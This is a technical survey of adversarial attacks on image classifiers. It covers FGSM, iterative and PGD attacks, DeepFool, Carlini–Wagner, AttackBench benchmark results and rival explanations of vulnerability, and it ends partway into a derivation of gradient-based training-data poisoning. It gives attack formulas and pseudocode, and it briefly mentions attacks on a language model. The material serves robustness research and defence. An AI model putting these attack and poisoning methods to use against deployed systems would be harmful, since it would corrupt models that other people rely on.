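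| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

(A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions of its input. An RBF, or radial basis function, unit responds strongly only to inputs near a stored point.)

Logistic regression had an error rate of 1.6% on unaltered digits and the MP-DBM 0.88%, so FGSM caused nearly all of their errors on the altered digits. The attack worked best on the simplest models, as expected, since the method is exact for logistic regression. The maxout network misclassified slightly fewer altered digits but was far more confident in its errors.

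The MP-DBM and the combined networks were tests of other explanations. The MP-DBM tested whether a model that also learns what real digits look like would resist the attack, and the combined networks tested whether averaging many models would cancel out their individual quirks. Neither approach helped much against the attack.

The preprocessing for CIFAR-10 gave the data a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so an epsilon of 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation and doesn't correspond to 0.1 on the [0,1] scale. The GoogLeNet result at an epsilon of 0.007 is a demonstration on one image, and the paper reports no error rate for it.

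Kurakin and colleagues later measured FGSM on ImageNet with the Inception v3 network. The error rate was 63% to 69% for epsilons from 2 to 32 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. The network already misclassified about 22% of unaltered pictures, so the attack added between 40 and 50 percentage points. These error rates are lower than most of the MNIST ones, but they don't show that Inception v3 was more robust, because the perturbations were smaller. An epsilon of 0.25 on MNIST is about 64 on the 0-to-255 scale, and Inception v3 lost about half its accuracy at an epsilon of 2.

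### Choosing epsilon

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observe that there is no general rule for choosing epsilon. To compare FGSM with DeepFool, they used the smallest epsilon at which FGSM fooled a network on 90% of the data. The resulting perturbations were three to five times longer than DeepFool's on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 13 and 25 times longer on two ImageNet networks. The comparison makes FGSM look worse than it is, because they gave every picture the same epsilon, including those that needed much less, and measured a max-norm attack by its L2 length. It still shows that FGSM is a poor way to estimate the smallest perturbation.

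The upper limit for epsilon should depend on the data. At 0.5 on the [0,1] scale, an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could be expected to label correctly. For photographs, Kurakin and colleagues used values of at most 16/255 in their physical-world experiments, because people saw such changes as slight noise or didn't notice them. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives 8/255 as the most common choice on CIFAR-10. If the result must be saved as an 8-bit image, the smallest useful value is 1/255.

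Trying several values of epsilon on each picture, within that limit, is worthwhile. The gradient doesn't depend on epsilon, so an attacker computes it once, and each further value needs only a forward pass. The attack counts as successful on a picture if any of these values changes the label.

### Why a larger step can do less

For a linear classifier with two classes, a larger epsilon never helps the defender. For a network it can, as a small addition to the three-feature classifier shows. Let the new score be

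2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ + 10 max(0, x₂ − 0.3)

The last term is a ReLU hidden unit, which outputs zero unless its input is positive. At the original input, x₂ is 0.1, so the unit is off and the gradient is the same as before. With an epsilon of 0.2, FGSM again reaches (0.3, 0.3, 0.0), which scores −0.3 and is misclassified. With an epsilon of 0.3, it reaches (0.2, 0.4, 0.0), where the unit is on and the score is 0.2, so the classifier is right again. The same limit allows adversarial examples such as (0.2, 0.3, 0.0), which scores −0.5. FGSM misses them because it never recomputes the gradient, but an iterative attack might find them.

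Something similar happens in real networks. Kurakin and colleagues attacked a standard Inception v3 with one step towards the least likely label. The network's accuracy was 27.2% at an epsilon of 8 and 29.5% at 16, so doubling the step did slightly less damage. In their physical-world paper, accuracy under FGSM hardly changed up to an epsilon of 32. It then fell slowly to almost zero at 128, but by that point people couldn't recognize the pictures either, so those last errors are not evidence of adversarial examples.

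Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report in a footnote that FGSM couldn't cause errors on 100% of the pictures in some datasets, however large they made epsilon. Clipping may be one reason. At an epsilon of 1 on the [0,1] scale, it leaves every pixel with a non-zero gradient fully black or fully white, so almost nothing of the original picture remains except the pattern of gradient signs. The network still assigns this pattern a label, which may happen to be correct. Another reason is that some pixels have gradients that were rounded to zero, so no epsilon will change them.

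Carlini and Wagner used the targeted version and searched for a suitable epsilon for each picture. With a random target label, some epsilon worked for 42% of MNIST digits, 51% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 2% of ImageNet pictures. They also tested the easiest and hardest target labels, which for ImageNet they picked from 100 random ones. With the hardest target the rates were 0%, 1% and 0%. With the easiest they were 100%, 99% and 100%, and the average epsilon on ImageNet was 0.004, about one 8-bit level. A single step evidently moves a picture out of its correct class much more reliably than it moves it into a particular other class. The 100% for ImageNet is compatible with the 63% to 69% from Kurakin and colleagues, who used the same epsilon for every picture and tried only one direction.

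### The case that networks are too linear

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the linear behavior of deep networks, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had blamed extreme nonlinearity. If a linear model has n weights with an average magnitude of m, FGSM shifts its score by εmn. The shift grows with the number of pixels, but the max norm of the perturbation doesn't, so many invisible changes to a large picture can add up to a large change in the score.

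A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If every weight has magnitude m, changing each value by one 8-bit level in the right direction shifts the score by about 590m. Random changes of the same size typically shift it by about 1.5m.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for FGSM to work. Engineers build ReLU and maxout networks from linear pieces to make them easier to train, and they tune sigmoid networks to stay in the nearly linear middle of their range. FGSM assumes linearity, so its success supports this view. An RBF network, which is much less linear, also made errors under FGSM, but its confidence in them was close to zero, which further supports the view.

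The dimension argument drew the most direct criticism. Tanay and Griffin (2016) argue in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that in a larger picture, the perturbation also has a larger score to overcome. If weights and pixels keep the same distribution, the original score grows in proportion to n, just as the shift does, so their ratio stays the same. The two tested this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplied the dimension by 51. A linear support vector machine had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. Fooling it on 99% of the digits took an L2 perturbation of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large size, or about 0.16 per pixel in each case.

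This result depends on how they added the dimensions. Most pixels in an enlarged picture repeat their neighbours, so their contributions to the score add up in the same way as before. If the contributions had random signs, they would partly cancel, and the score would grow only with √n while the shift would still grow with n. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument would then hold. Dimension matters when the weights and the input are poorly aligned, a condition neither side stated.

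Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with 10,000 dimensions and no adversarial examples. The left half of each picture is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A trained classifier ignores the left half and weights the right half evenly. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to cross its boundary, and people would also see that picture as halfway between the classes. High dimension and linearity are therefore not enough on their own to produce adversarial examples.

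### What proofs and measurements have added

Networks with random weights are a case where weights and input are poorly aligned, and several groups have proved that one gradient step fools them. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves this for two-layer networks and notes that some other networks resist one-step attacks. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to deeper networks of fixed depth. They proved that the necessary L2 perturbation, relative to the length of the input, shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, where d is the input dimension. Their proof relies on showing that such networks are very close to linear. If the depth grows fast enough with d, however, the network's output becomes almost constant and the adversarial examples disappear.

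Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the limit on the network's width. They also needed the function to be nearly linear only along the gradient, rather than in every direction around the input. All these theorems describe networks before training. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear and are vulnerable for the same reason.

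The evidence for trained networks is experimental. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a 4 along the FGSM direction and plotted the ten logits of a maxout network as epsilon varied. The logits changed along straight segments, which proves little because a maxout network is piecewise linear by construction. The wrong labels also persisted over wide ranges of epsilon. This result is more informative, since it is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples sit in tiny, scattered pockets.

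Carlini and Wagner took the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10 and moved in a straight line from each image to an adversarial example made with their own attack. The logit of the target label rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. This supports the linear view over the short distances that a strong attack needs, but it is little evidence about the longer steps of FGSM. A correlation of 0.9 is also compatible with considerable curvature. For example, x² has a correlation of 0.97 with x between 0 and 1, yet its slope at 0 is zero, so an attacker starting there could not use the gradient to choose a direction.

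Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, looked at many directions at once. For 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which the boundary was closest, then measured the distance to it in random directions between them. The distance grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions. Adversarial examples therefore fill broad, continuous regions near ordinary pictures, as Goodfellow and colleagues had claimed. (The measurements include only boundary points that are valid images, which covered at least 40% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network.)

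The same study undermines the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Paiton and colleagues found that vulnerability increases with the curvature of a network's boundaries, and that adversarial training, which makes a network more robust, also makes its boundaries flatter. The linear case helps explain how a network with flat boundaries can be robust. The max-norm distance to a linear classifier's boundary is |s|/‖w‖₁, so the classifier is robust if its weights are small compared with its score. Linearity makes the effect of a step predictable, but the size of the gradient determines how harmful the step is.

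### Rival accounts of the sensitive directions

In Tanay and Griffin's own explanation, natural pictures occupy only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pictures. Training forces the boundary to separate the classes on the sheet but hardly constrains its angle to the sheet, so the boundary can tilt until it lies almost flat against the data. Suppose the two classes sit at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with the second feature always zero. A classifier with the score x₁ has its boundary 1 unit from each class. A classifier with the score x₁ + 100x₂ labels the data identically, but its boundary is only about 0.01 from each class.

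Real data vary a little in every direction, so tilting the boundary changes some labels. Tanay and Griffin calculated that with a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the labels. They also found that weak regularization, which lets a model fit its training data too closely, produces strong tilting in linear classifiers. This account doesn't require nonlinearity, so it is compatible with FGSM, which remains exact for a tilted logistic regression. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to deep networks and conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt.

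In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to features of the data. As Montanari and Wu summarize the proposal, data contain "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the label but that an imperceptible change can alter. A classifier trained only for accuracy uses them along with everything else. Montanari and Wu add that this explanation does not in itself conflict with approximate linearity. It can't be the whole explanation if *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) is right that some adversarial examples work without adding or removing such features. That paper calls these examples "adversarial bugs" and proposes a way to identify them with an ensemble of models.

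Another possible explanation for adversarial vulnerability is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and moving along one also affects others. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that changing the amount of superposition in toy models changed their robustness, and vice versa. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they showed only that changing robustness changed superposition, which leaves open whether superposition causes the vulnerability of full-sized networks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that linearity only makes gradient attacks possible, while the overlap between features determines which directions are sensitive.

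Salvatore and colleagues studied the whole region of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until a CIFAR-10 network was at least 90% confident of a given class. The resulting images for one class varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 20 or fewer for natural pictures of that class. A region that extends in so many dimensions passes close to almost every picture, so a small step is enough to enter it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust. This is a correlation, backed by a calculation for idealized ellipsoids, and it doesn't explain why training produces such regions. Gorton and Lewis wrote in 2025 that researchers had reached no consensus on the fundamental mechanism, and the competing accounts published since then suggest this is still true.

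## Iterative attacks and what they gain over the early ones

FGSM takes a single step of the maximum allowed size in a direction computed at the original image, so it can't correct its course. The L-BFGS attack can, but it is slow, and its loss function makes it overshoot. Four attacks published between 2015 and 2017 fix these faults, and new attacks still build on them.

### A new gradient after each small step

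The basic iterative method, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced in their physical-world paper, splits FGSM's single step into many small ones and computes a new gradient after each:

x₀ = x and xₙ₊₁ = clip(xₙ + α sign(∇L(xₙ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. The clip function keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and within the valid range. Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 on the 0-to-255 scale and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which is 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. A pixel needs ε steps to reach the limit, so the formula leaves only a few spare steps for pixels that change direction.

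The small classifier with a ReLU unit, whose score is 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ + 10 max(0, x₂ − 0.3), shows the gain. With an epsilon of 0.3, FGSM overshot the adversarial region and left the label unchanged. The basic iterative method, with the same epsilon and steps of 0.1, gives the following results.

| Step | Input | Score | Label changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.1, 0.2) | 0.9 | no |
| 1 | (0.4, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.3 | no |
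| 2 | (0.3, 0.3, 0.0) | −0.3 | yes |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.4, 0.0) | 0.2 | no |
| 4 | (0.2, 0.3, 0.0) | −0.5 | yes |
| 5 | (0.2, 0.4, 0.0) | 0.2 | no |

The calculation treats the unit's slope at exactly 0.3 as zero, as common software does. The attack succeeds at the second step and reaches the lowest possible score, −0.5, at the fourth. After that it alternates between the last two points, because the fixed step is too long for the attack to settle. An implementation that returns only its final point would therefore succeed after four steps and fail after five. Cinà and colleagues found that many implementations do return only the last point, a problem that can be fixed by saving the best point found so far.

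Kurakin and colleagues also proposed a targeted version, because some errors on ImageNet are uninteresting, such as confusing two breeds of sled dog. Their iterative least-likely-class method picks the label y_LL to which the network gives the lowest probability for the original picture, and lowers the loss on that label:

xₙ₊₁ = clip(xₙ − α sign(∇L(xₙ, y_LL)))

In their larger study of ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues report that the network misclassified more than 99% of the pictures this method produced, compared with 63% to 69% for FGSM. The untargeted version did better than FGSM at epsilons below 48 but stopped improving beyond that. These results count any wrong label as an error, so the 99% is not the rate at which the network gave the least likely label.

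### Random starts and projection

The basic iterative method always starts at the original picture, so running it twice gives the same result. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a random point within epsilon of the picture instead. An attacker can then restart the search as often as the budget allows, and one success is enough. They call the attack projected gradient descent (PGD), although it climbs the loss:

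```
δ = random vector with every entry between −ε and ε
repeat k times:
    g = gradient of L(x + δ, y) with respect to the input
    δ = δ + α · sign(g)
    δ = clip(δ, −ε, ε)              # projection, max norm
    δ = clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x       # keeps the image valid
```

Projection means moving to the nearest allowed point. In the max norm, this is the same as clipping. In the L2 norm, the attack takes the step αg/‖g‖₂ and, if δ is then longer than ε, multiplies δ by ε/‖δ‖₂.

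Anyone implementing these attacks from the papers should check the formulas. The rule printed by Mądry and colleagues takes the gradient at the original image x in every step. Taken literally, it would repeat the same direction each time and lose the advantage over FGSM. Carlini and Wagner restate the iterative method so that it clips each step separately, which would not keep the total change within epsilon.

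The loss of a deep network has many local maxima within epsilon of a picture. Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD stops at poor ones by running it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several pictures. The searches ended at points about as far apart as random points would be, but with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much better maxima, though they acknowledged that there might be isolated higher maxima that gradient methods rarely find.

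They also measured how much the extra gradients gain, on networks that they had made more robust by training them on PGD examples.

| Data and epsilon | Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | none | 0 | 98.8% |
| | FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| | PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| | PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| | PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | none | 0 | 87.3% |
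| | FGSM | 1 | 56.1% |
| | PGD, 7 steps | 7 | 50.0% |
| | PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 45.8% |

On CIFAR-10, FGSM overstates robust accuracy by at least 10 percentage points. On MNIST the gap is smaller, at 6.3 points, but the error rate more than doubles, from 4.4% under FGSM to 10.7% under the strongest attack.

The gain is much smaller on a network that is easy to attack. FGSM alone cut the accuracy of an ordinary MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%, so PGD could lower it by at most another 6.4 points. Mądry and colleagues add that when epsilon is small, the loss is often so close to linear that FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD. The gain therefore also depends on how curved the loss is within epsilon.

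### DeepFool and the nearest boundary

FGSM and PGD need an epsilon, whereas DeepFool finds a perturbation size for each picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed it as a faster minimum-norm attack than L-BFGS. It treats the classifier as linear, moves to the boundary that this assumption predicts, and repeats the calculation there. With two classes and a score f, each step is

rᵢ = −(f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²) ∇f(xᵢ)

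DeepFool computes each step with the formula for the smallest input change that reaches a linear classifier's decision boundary, using the network's gradient in place of the weights. It stops as soon as the label changes. Because the steps can converge to a point exactly on the boundary, it multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 to cross it.

With more than two classes, the attack has to choose which boundary to approach. For every other label k it computes

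- the gap between the scores, f′ₖ = fₖ(xᵢ) − f_y(xᵢ), where y is the label the network gave the original picture
- the gradient of that gap, w′ₖ = ∇fₖ(xᵢ) − ∇f_y(xᵢ)
- the estimated distance to the boundary, |f′ₖ| / ‖w′ₖ‖₂

It then moves towards the label with the smallest distance, by (|f′ₖ| / ‖w′ₖ‖²) w′ₖ. The chosen label can change from one step to the next. Each step needs a gradient for every label it considers, so ten steps on a ten-class problem take about a hundred gradients.

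In the max norm, the step becomes (|f′ₖ| / ‖w′ₖ‖₁) sign(w′ₖ). This is an FGSM-style step on the difference between two scores, with its size computed from that difference, so epsilon no longer has to be guessed. Guessing epsilon was the main difficulty in using FGSM to estimate a smallest perturbation.

DeepFool is greedy, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that it may not find the shortest perturbation. For example, if a classifier has one feature x and the score 4 − x², the nearest boundary to x = 1 is at x = 2, a distance of 1. At x = 1, the score is 3 and the slope is −2, so the first step has a length of 1.5 and ends at x = 2.5. The label has already changed at that point, so the attack stops with a perturbation 50% longer than necessary.

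### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner kept the L-BFGS attack's penalty on distance and looked for a better loss to combine with it. They tried seven losses with three ways of keeping pixels valid. The best loss gave perturbations about a third as long as the worst, while the way of keeping pixels valid mattered much less for the best losses. For a target label t they chose

f(x′) = max(max over i ≠ t of zᵢ(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ)

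where the zᵢ are the logits. With κ = 0, which they used in their main tests, the loss is the lead of the strongest other label over the target. It becomes zero as soon as the target draws level. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the target leads by κ, which gives a more confident error.

The original three-feature classifier, with the weights w = (2, −3, 1) and a score of 0.9, shows why this helps. The attack minimizes

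‖r‖² + c max(0.9 + w·r, 0)

While the score is positive, the solution is r = −(c/2)w, which lowers the score by 7c, so the score reaches zero when c is about 0.129. For any larger c, the solution stays at the shortest perturbation, 0.24, because going further would increase the distance term without lowering the loss. With cross-entropy, weighting the loss and the squared distance equally produced a perturbation of 0.51, and only one exact constant produced the shortest perturbation.

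In a real network the constant still matters. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and that above 1 it always succeeded but found longer perturbations. They therefore search for a suitable c for each picture. The complete L2 attack minimizes

‖½(tanh(v) + 1) − x‖² + c f(½(tanh(v) + 1))

over v, with the tanh substitution that keeps every pixel valid. In their tests of the different losses, they tried 20 values of c for each picture and ran the Adam optimizer for 10,000 iterations on each. That is 200,000 gradients, though Adam usually came close to its final result within the first 1,000 iterations. The attack can also start from several random points near the picture, to reduce the risk of a poor local minimum.

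The max norm needs a different penalty. Its gradient depends only on the pixel with the largest change, so the optimizer shrinks that pixel while another one grows, and then switches back. Carlini and Wagner instead penalize every change above a threshold τ:

minimize c f(x + δ) + Σ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

The threshold starts at 1. Whenever all changes are below it, the attack lowers it by a tenth and runs again. (The printed formula leaves out the absolute value, without which large negative changes would cost nothing.)

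Carlini and Wagner's perturbations were shorter than DeepFool's in the L2 norm, averaging 1.36 against 2.11 on MNIST, 0.17 against 0.85 on CIFAR-10, and 0.32 against 0.91 on ImageNet. Their attack had an advantage, because they ran it once for each of many target labels and kept the easiest, while DeepFool ran once. Even so, DeepFool's distances can't have been close to the minimum.

### One step against many on the same images

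Carlini and Wagner also compared targeted versions of FGSM, the iterative method and their own attack in the max norm. They used the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, and 1,000 ImageNet images that the network classified correctly. The FGSM success rates are those given earlier, and they searched for the iterative method's epsilon on each image in the same way. Each cell gives the average max-norm change on the [0,1] scale, followed by the success rate.

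| Target | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | FGSM | 0.22 (100%) | 0.015 (99%) | 0.004 (100%) |
| | Iterative | 0.14 (100%) | 0.0078 (100%) | 0.004 (100%) |
| | Carlini–Wagner | 0.13 (100%) | 0.0092 (100%) | 0.004 (100%) |
| Random | FGSM | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |
| | Iterative | 0.19 (100%) | 0.014 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) |
| | Carlini–Wagner | 0.16 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) |
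| Hardest | FGSM | none (0%) | 0.34 (1%) | none (0%) |
| | Iterative | 0.26 (100%) | 0.023 (100%) | 0.03 (98%) |
| | Carlini–Wagner | 0.23 (100%) | 0.019 (100%) | 0.01 (100%) |

The averages include only successful attacks, so they favor FGSM. Its 0.26 on MNIST with random targets comes from the 42% of images where it worked, presumably the easier ones, while the iterative method's 0.19 includes all the images.

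Most of the improvement over FGSM comes from recomputing the gradient. The Carlini–Wagner attack shortens the perturbations further, by 16% on MNIST and 40% on ImageNet with random targets. On CIFAR-10 with the easiest target, however, the iterative method found smaller changes than the Carlini–Wagner attack did, although Carlini and Wagner write that their attacks find closer examples on all three datasets.

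### Why one step reaches some wrong label but not a chosen one

On ImageNet, all three attacks reach 100% success at the same distortion of 0.004 when any wrong label will do (the paper's "untargeted" column). That is about one level of an 8-bit image, the smallest change an image file can store. The iterative method used steps of 1/256, so its first step already used nearly all of that distortion and was almost the same as an FGSM step. FGSM could also try up to 100 target labels on each image, which gave it many directions to try. The tie shows that these images lie extremely close to a decision boundary, but it doesn't show which attack is better.

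With random targets, a small enough perturbation still exists. The Carlini–Wagner attack found one on every image, with an average size of 0.006, but FGSM found one on only 2% of the images at any epsilon. FGSM's problem is therefore its direction. The gradient of cross-entropy for a target label t is

∇L(x, t) = p₁∇z₁ + … + pₖ∇zₖ − ∇z_t

where pᵢ is the probability of label i. At the original picture, nearly all the probability belongs to the correct label y, so the gradient is roughly ∇z_y − ∇z_t. The step lowers the correct label's logit relative to the target's and ignores the other 998 labels, any of which may rise faster than the target.

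This happens, for example, in a classifier with three labels. Let a and b be the changes to two features, and let the logits be 1.5 for the correct label A, 20a + 40b for label B, and 30a + 10b for the target C. At the start, the targeted attack raises both features.

| Attack | Change (a, b) | A | B | C | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | A |
| FGSM, epsilon 0.1 | (0.1, 0.1) | 1.5 | 6 | 4 | B |
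| Iterative, first step of 0.05 | (0.05, 0.05) | 1.5 | 3 | 2 | B |
| Iterative, second step of 0.05 | (0.1, 0) | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | C |

FGSM can't reach C with any epsilon, because B always scores higher than C along its direction. After the iterative attack's first step, B has most of the probability, so the next step lowers B's probability and moves the second feature in the opposite direction. If the attacker only needs a wrong label, one step with an epsilon just above 0.025 produces B, and no smaller change works.

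A single step can fail to produce a chosen label even when the logits are exactly linear, as they are in this example, because the probabilities in the gradient change as the input moves. In a deep network, curvature adds to the problem.

### Making a comparison fair

Researchers should compare attacks on the same model and images, under the same norm, epsilon and target rule. Changing the target rule alone moved FGSM's success rate on ImageNet from 100% to 2%. If one attack runs only on correctly classified images and another runs on all of them, the second attack's success rate includes the network's ordinary errors. Testers can put minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks on the same scale by searching for the smallest epsilon at which the fixed-budget attack succeeds on each image.

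A comparison of search methods must also use the same loss for each method. In Carlini and Wagner's MNIST tests with random targets, the same optimizer succeeded in 44% of cases when the loss measured how far the target class was behind in probability, and in 100% when it measured the difference in logits. A paper that introduces both a new loss and a new update rule should therefore test each separately.

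It is better to compare attacks by counting forward and backward passes than by counting iterations or measuring running time. DeepFool needs several gradients per iteration, and restarts or a search over c multiply the number of passes an attack needs. Running time depends on the hardware and on how well the code uses it. Running FGSM from 20 random starting points takes as many gradients as 20 steps of PGD, so comparing those two shows what PGD gains by following one path instead of trying unrelated directions.

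### How AttackBench ranks attacks

AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, builds most of these rules into one procedure. It wraps the model in code that counts forward and backward passes and stops the attack after a total of 2,000 per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary iterations. It saves the smallest successful perturbation found, even if the attack later moves away from it. For fixed-budget attacks, it adds a search over epsilon. All the attacks have an untargeted goal and run with their default settings as far as possible.

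The ranking uses the curve of robust accuracy against epsilon. A stronger attack pushes the curve down sooner and leaves less area under it. For each image, the benchmark takes the smallest perturbation that any attack found and combines these into the curve of an ideal attack. An attack's score on one model, its local optimality, is then

(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

where ρ is the model's ordinary accuracy, ε₀ is the epsilon at which the ideal attack leaves no correct answers, and A and A* are the areas under the attack's curve and the ideal one. Suppose ρ is 0.95, ε₀ is 10, A is 4 and A* is 2. The score is 5.5/7.5, or 73%. Global optimality is the average score over all the models. A score of 100% means that no tested attack did better on any image, which still doesn't prove that the perturbations are the smallest possible.

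The version published in 2025 covers five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, most of them defended. These are some of its results for CIFAR-10 in the max norm.

| Attack | Global optimality | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, targeted version | 97.6% | 629 | 584 |
| APGD | 97.5% | 775 | 755 |
| Basic iterative method | 94.6% | 999 | 989 |
| PGD | 93.2% | 1,000 | 990 |
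| FGSM | 62.9% | 40 | 20 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 62.5% | 1,321 | 640 |
| DeepFool | 46.8% | 129 | 128 |

(APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and it is part of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing defences. The last three rows are among the five worst results the benchmark lists for this norm.)

The basic iterative method came third, only three points behind the leaders, a strong result for an attack from 2016. It also scored slightly higher than PGD, so the random start had no visible benefit here, although the two results come from different software libraries. FGSM reached two-thirds of the iterative method's score with a fiftieth of its backward passes. The Carlini–Wagner attack scored low partly because Cinà and colleagues had to fit its search over c and its iterations under the cap of 2,000 passes, so its score is weak evidence of how well it performs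 with a full budget.

None of the top-ranked attacks uses a fixed step size. Cinà and colleagues conclude that shrinking the steps during the search helps it converge, which is consistent with the ReLU classifier's alternating scores.

Differences between implementations were sometimes larger than differences between attacks. On ImageNet in the max norm, APGD scored 97% in one library and 39.1% in the original code. The library's default loss was based on logits, while the original used cross-entropy. For CIFAR-10 in the L1 norm, another library's version fell from about 91% to 26%, because it made five random starts instead of one and ran out of passes before trying smaller epsilons. A paper should therefore name the library, version and settings of its baseline as well as the attack.

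AttackBench is meant to grow, but its website gives the same numbers of attacks, implementations and models as the AttackBench paper. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) repeats the published findings, including that APGD is among the few attacks that do consistently well. Both the website and the AttackBench paper give a total of 815 comparisons, but the paper's counts for the two datasets, 510 and 140, add up to only 650.

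### What recent papers use as baselines

PGD and APGD have replaced FGSM as the standard baseline attacks. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes them as almost the universal benchmark for robustness, and FGSM as foundational. The paper's own attack still moves by the sign of the gradient and clips to epsilon, but it changes the loss. The paper shows two altered versions of one CIFAR-10-sized problem with ten labels, both made with an epsilon of 8/255. The first has the higher loss, 1.196, but the network still gives the correct label, with a probability of 30%. The second has a loss of only 1.057, but the network gives a wrong label, with a probability of 57%.

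Cross-entropy depends only on the correct label's probability, so it doesn't always show whether a wrong label has become more probable. With ten labels, a loss below 0.69 means that the correct label has more than half the probability, so the model must predict it. A loss above 2.30 means that the correct label has less than a tenth, so the model must predict another label. Between those values, the prediction could be right or wrong. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD runs end at similar losses, but runs with similar losses can still produce different labels. Carlini and Wagner's loss already addressed this weakness by comparing the target label with its strongest rival. Liu and colleagues report that their attack is stronger and more efficient than earlier ones. PGD and APGD are the right baselines for such a claim, and showing that the attack also beats FGSM would add little.

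FGSM is still a useful baseline for claims about speed. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) replaces its backward pass with a linear prediction of the gradient. On one language model, this produced successful attacks about six times as fast, but the success rate fell from 12.6% to 6.8%. The comparison is informative because both attacks take one step of the same size and differ only in where the gradient comes from. In the same tests, PGD with exact gradients had a 35.6% success rate after ten steps, much higher than either one-step attack.

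Research on transfer still uses FGSM as a starting point. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) compares many attacks that modify the iterative version of FGSM, usually by changing how they compute the update direction. One averages the gradient at the current point with the gradient at a point slightly ahead, and others add momentum. The natural baseline for these attacks is the unmodified iterative method, because comparing against it isolates the effect of the modification. A comparison with single-step FGSM would mix that effect with the gain from taking more steps.

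Papers on defences still list the early attacks. *E-SMAD* (2026), which proposes a defence made of several student models, presents FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack as representative, and remarks that iterating sometimes raises the success rate only marginally over FGSM. A marginal gain is plausible on an undefended network, where one step may already cause most of the possible errors. On Mądry and colleagues' defended CIFAR-10 network, however, 20 steps caused errors on a further tenth of all test images.

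## Poisoning, or using gradients to corrupt the training data

To poison training data using gradients, an attacker has to calculate how changing the data would change the model trained on it. Researchers could do this for support vector machines in 2012. It proved much harder for neural networks, and the results of one of the first attempts, in 2017, are less alarming than they look.

### A training problem inside an attack problem

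Let x_p be a poisoned training point with a label that the attacker has fixed. The attacker wants to solve

maximize L_clean(ŵ) over x_p, where ŵ minimizes L_train(w, x_p) over w

L_clean is the loss on a set of clean examples that the attacker holds, and L_train is the loss on all the training data, including the poisoned point. This is a bilevel problem because every candidate for x_p requires solving a second problem, which is training the model.

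The poisoned point affects the clean loss only through the weights. By the chain rule, the gradient the attacker needs is

(∂ŵ/∂x_p)ᵀ ∇L_clean(ŵ)

Backpropagation gives ∇L_clean in the usual way. The difficult part is ∂ŵ/∂x_p, the response of the trained weights to a change in the poisoned point. When training has finished, the gradient of the training loss with respect to the weights is zero, and it must stay zero as x_p moves. Differentiating that condition gives

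∂ŵ/∂x_p = −H⁻¹M

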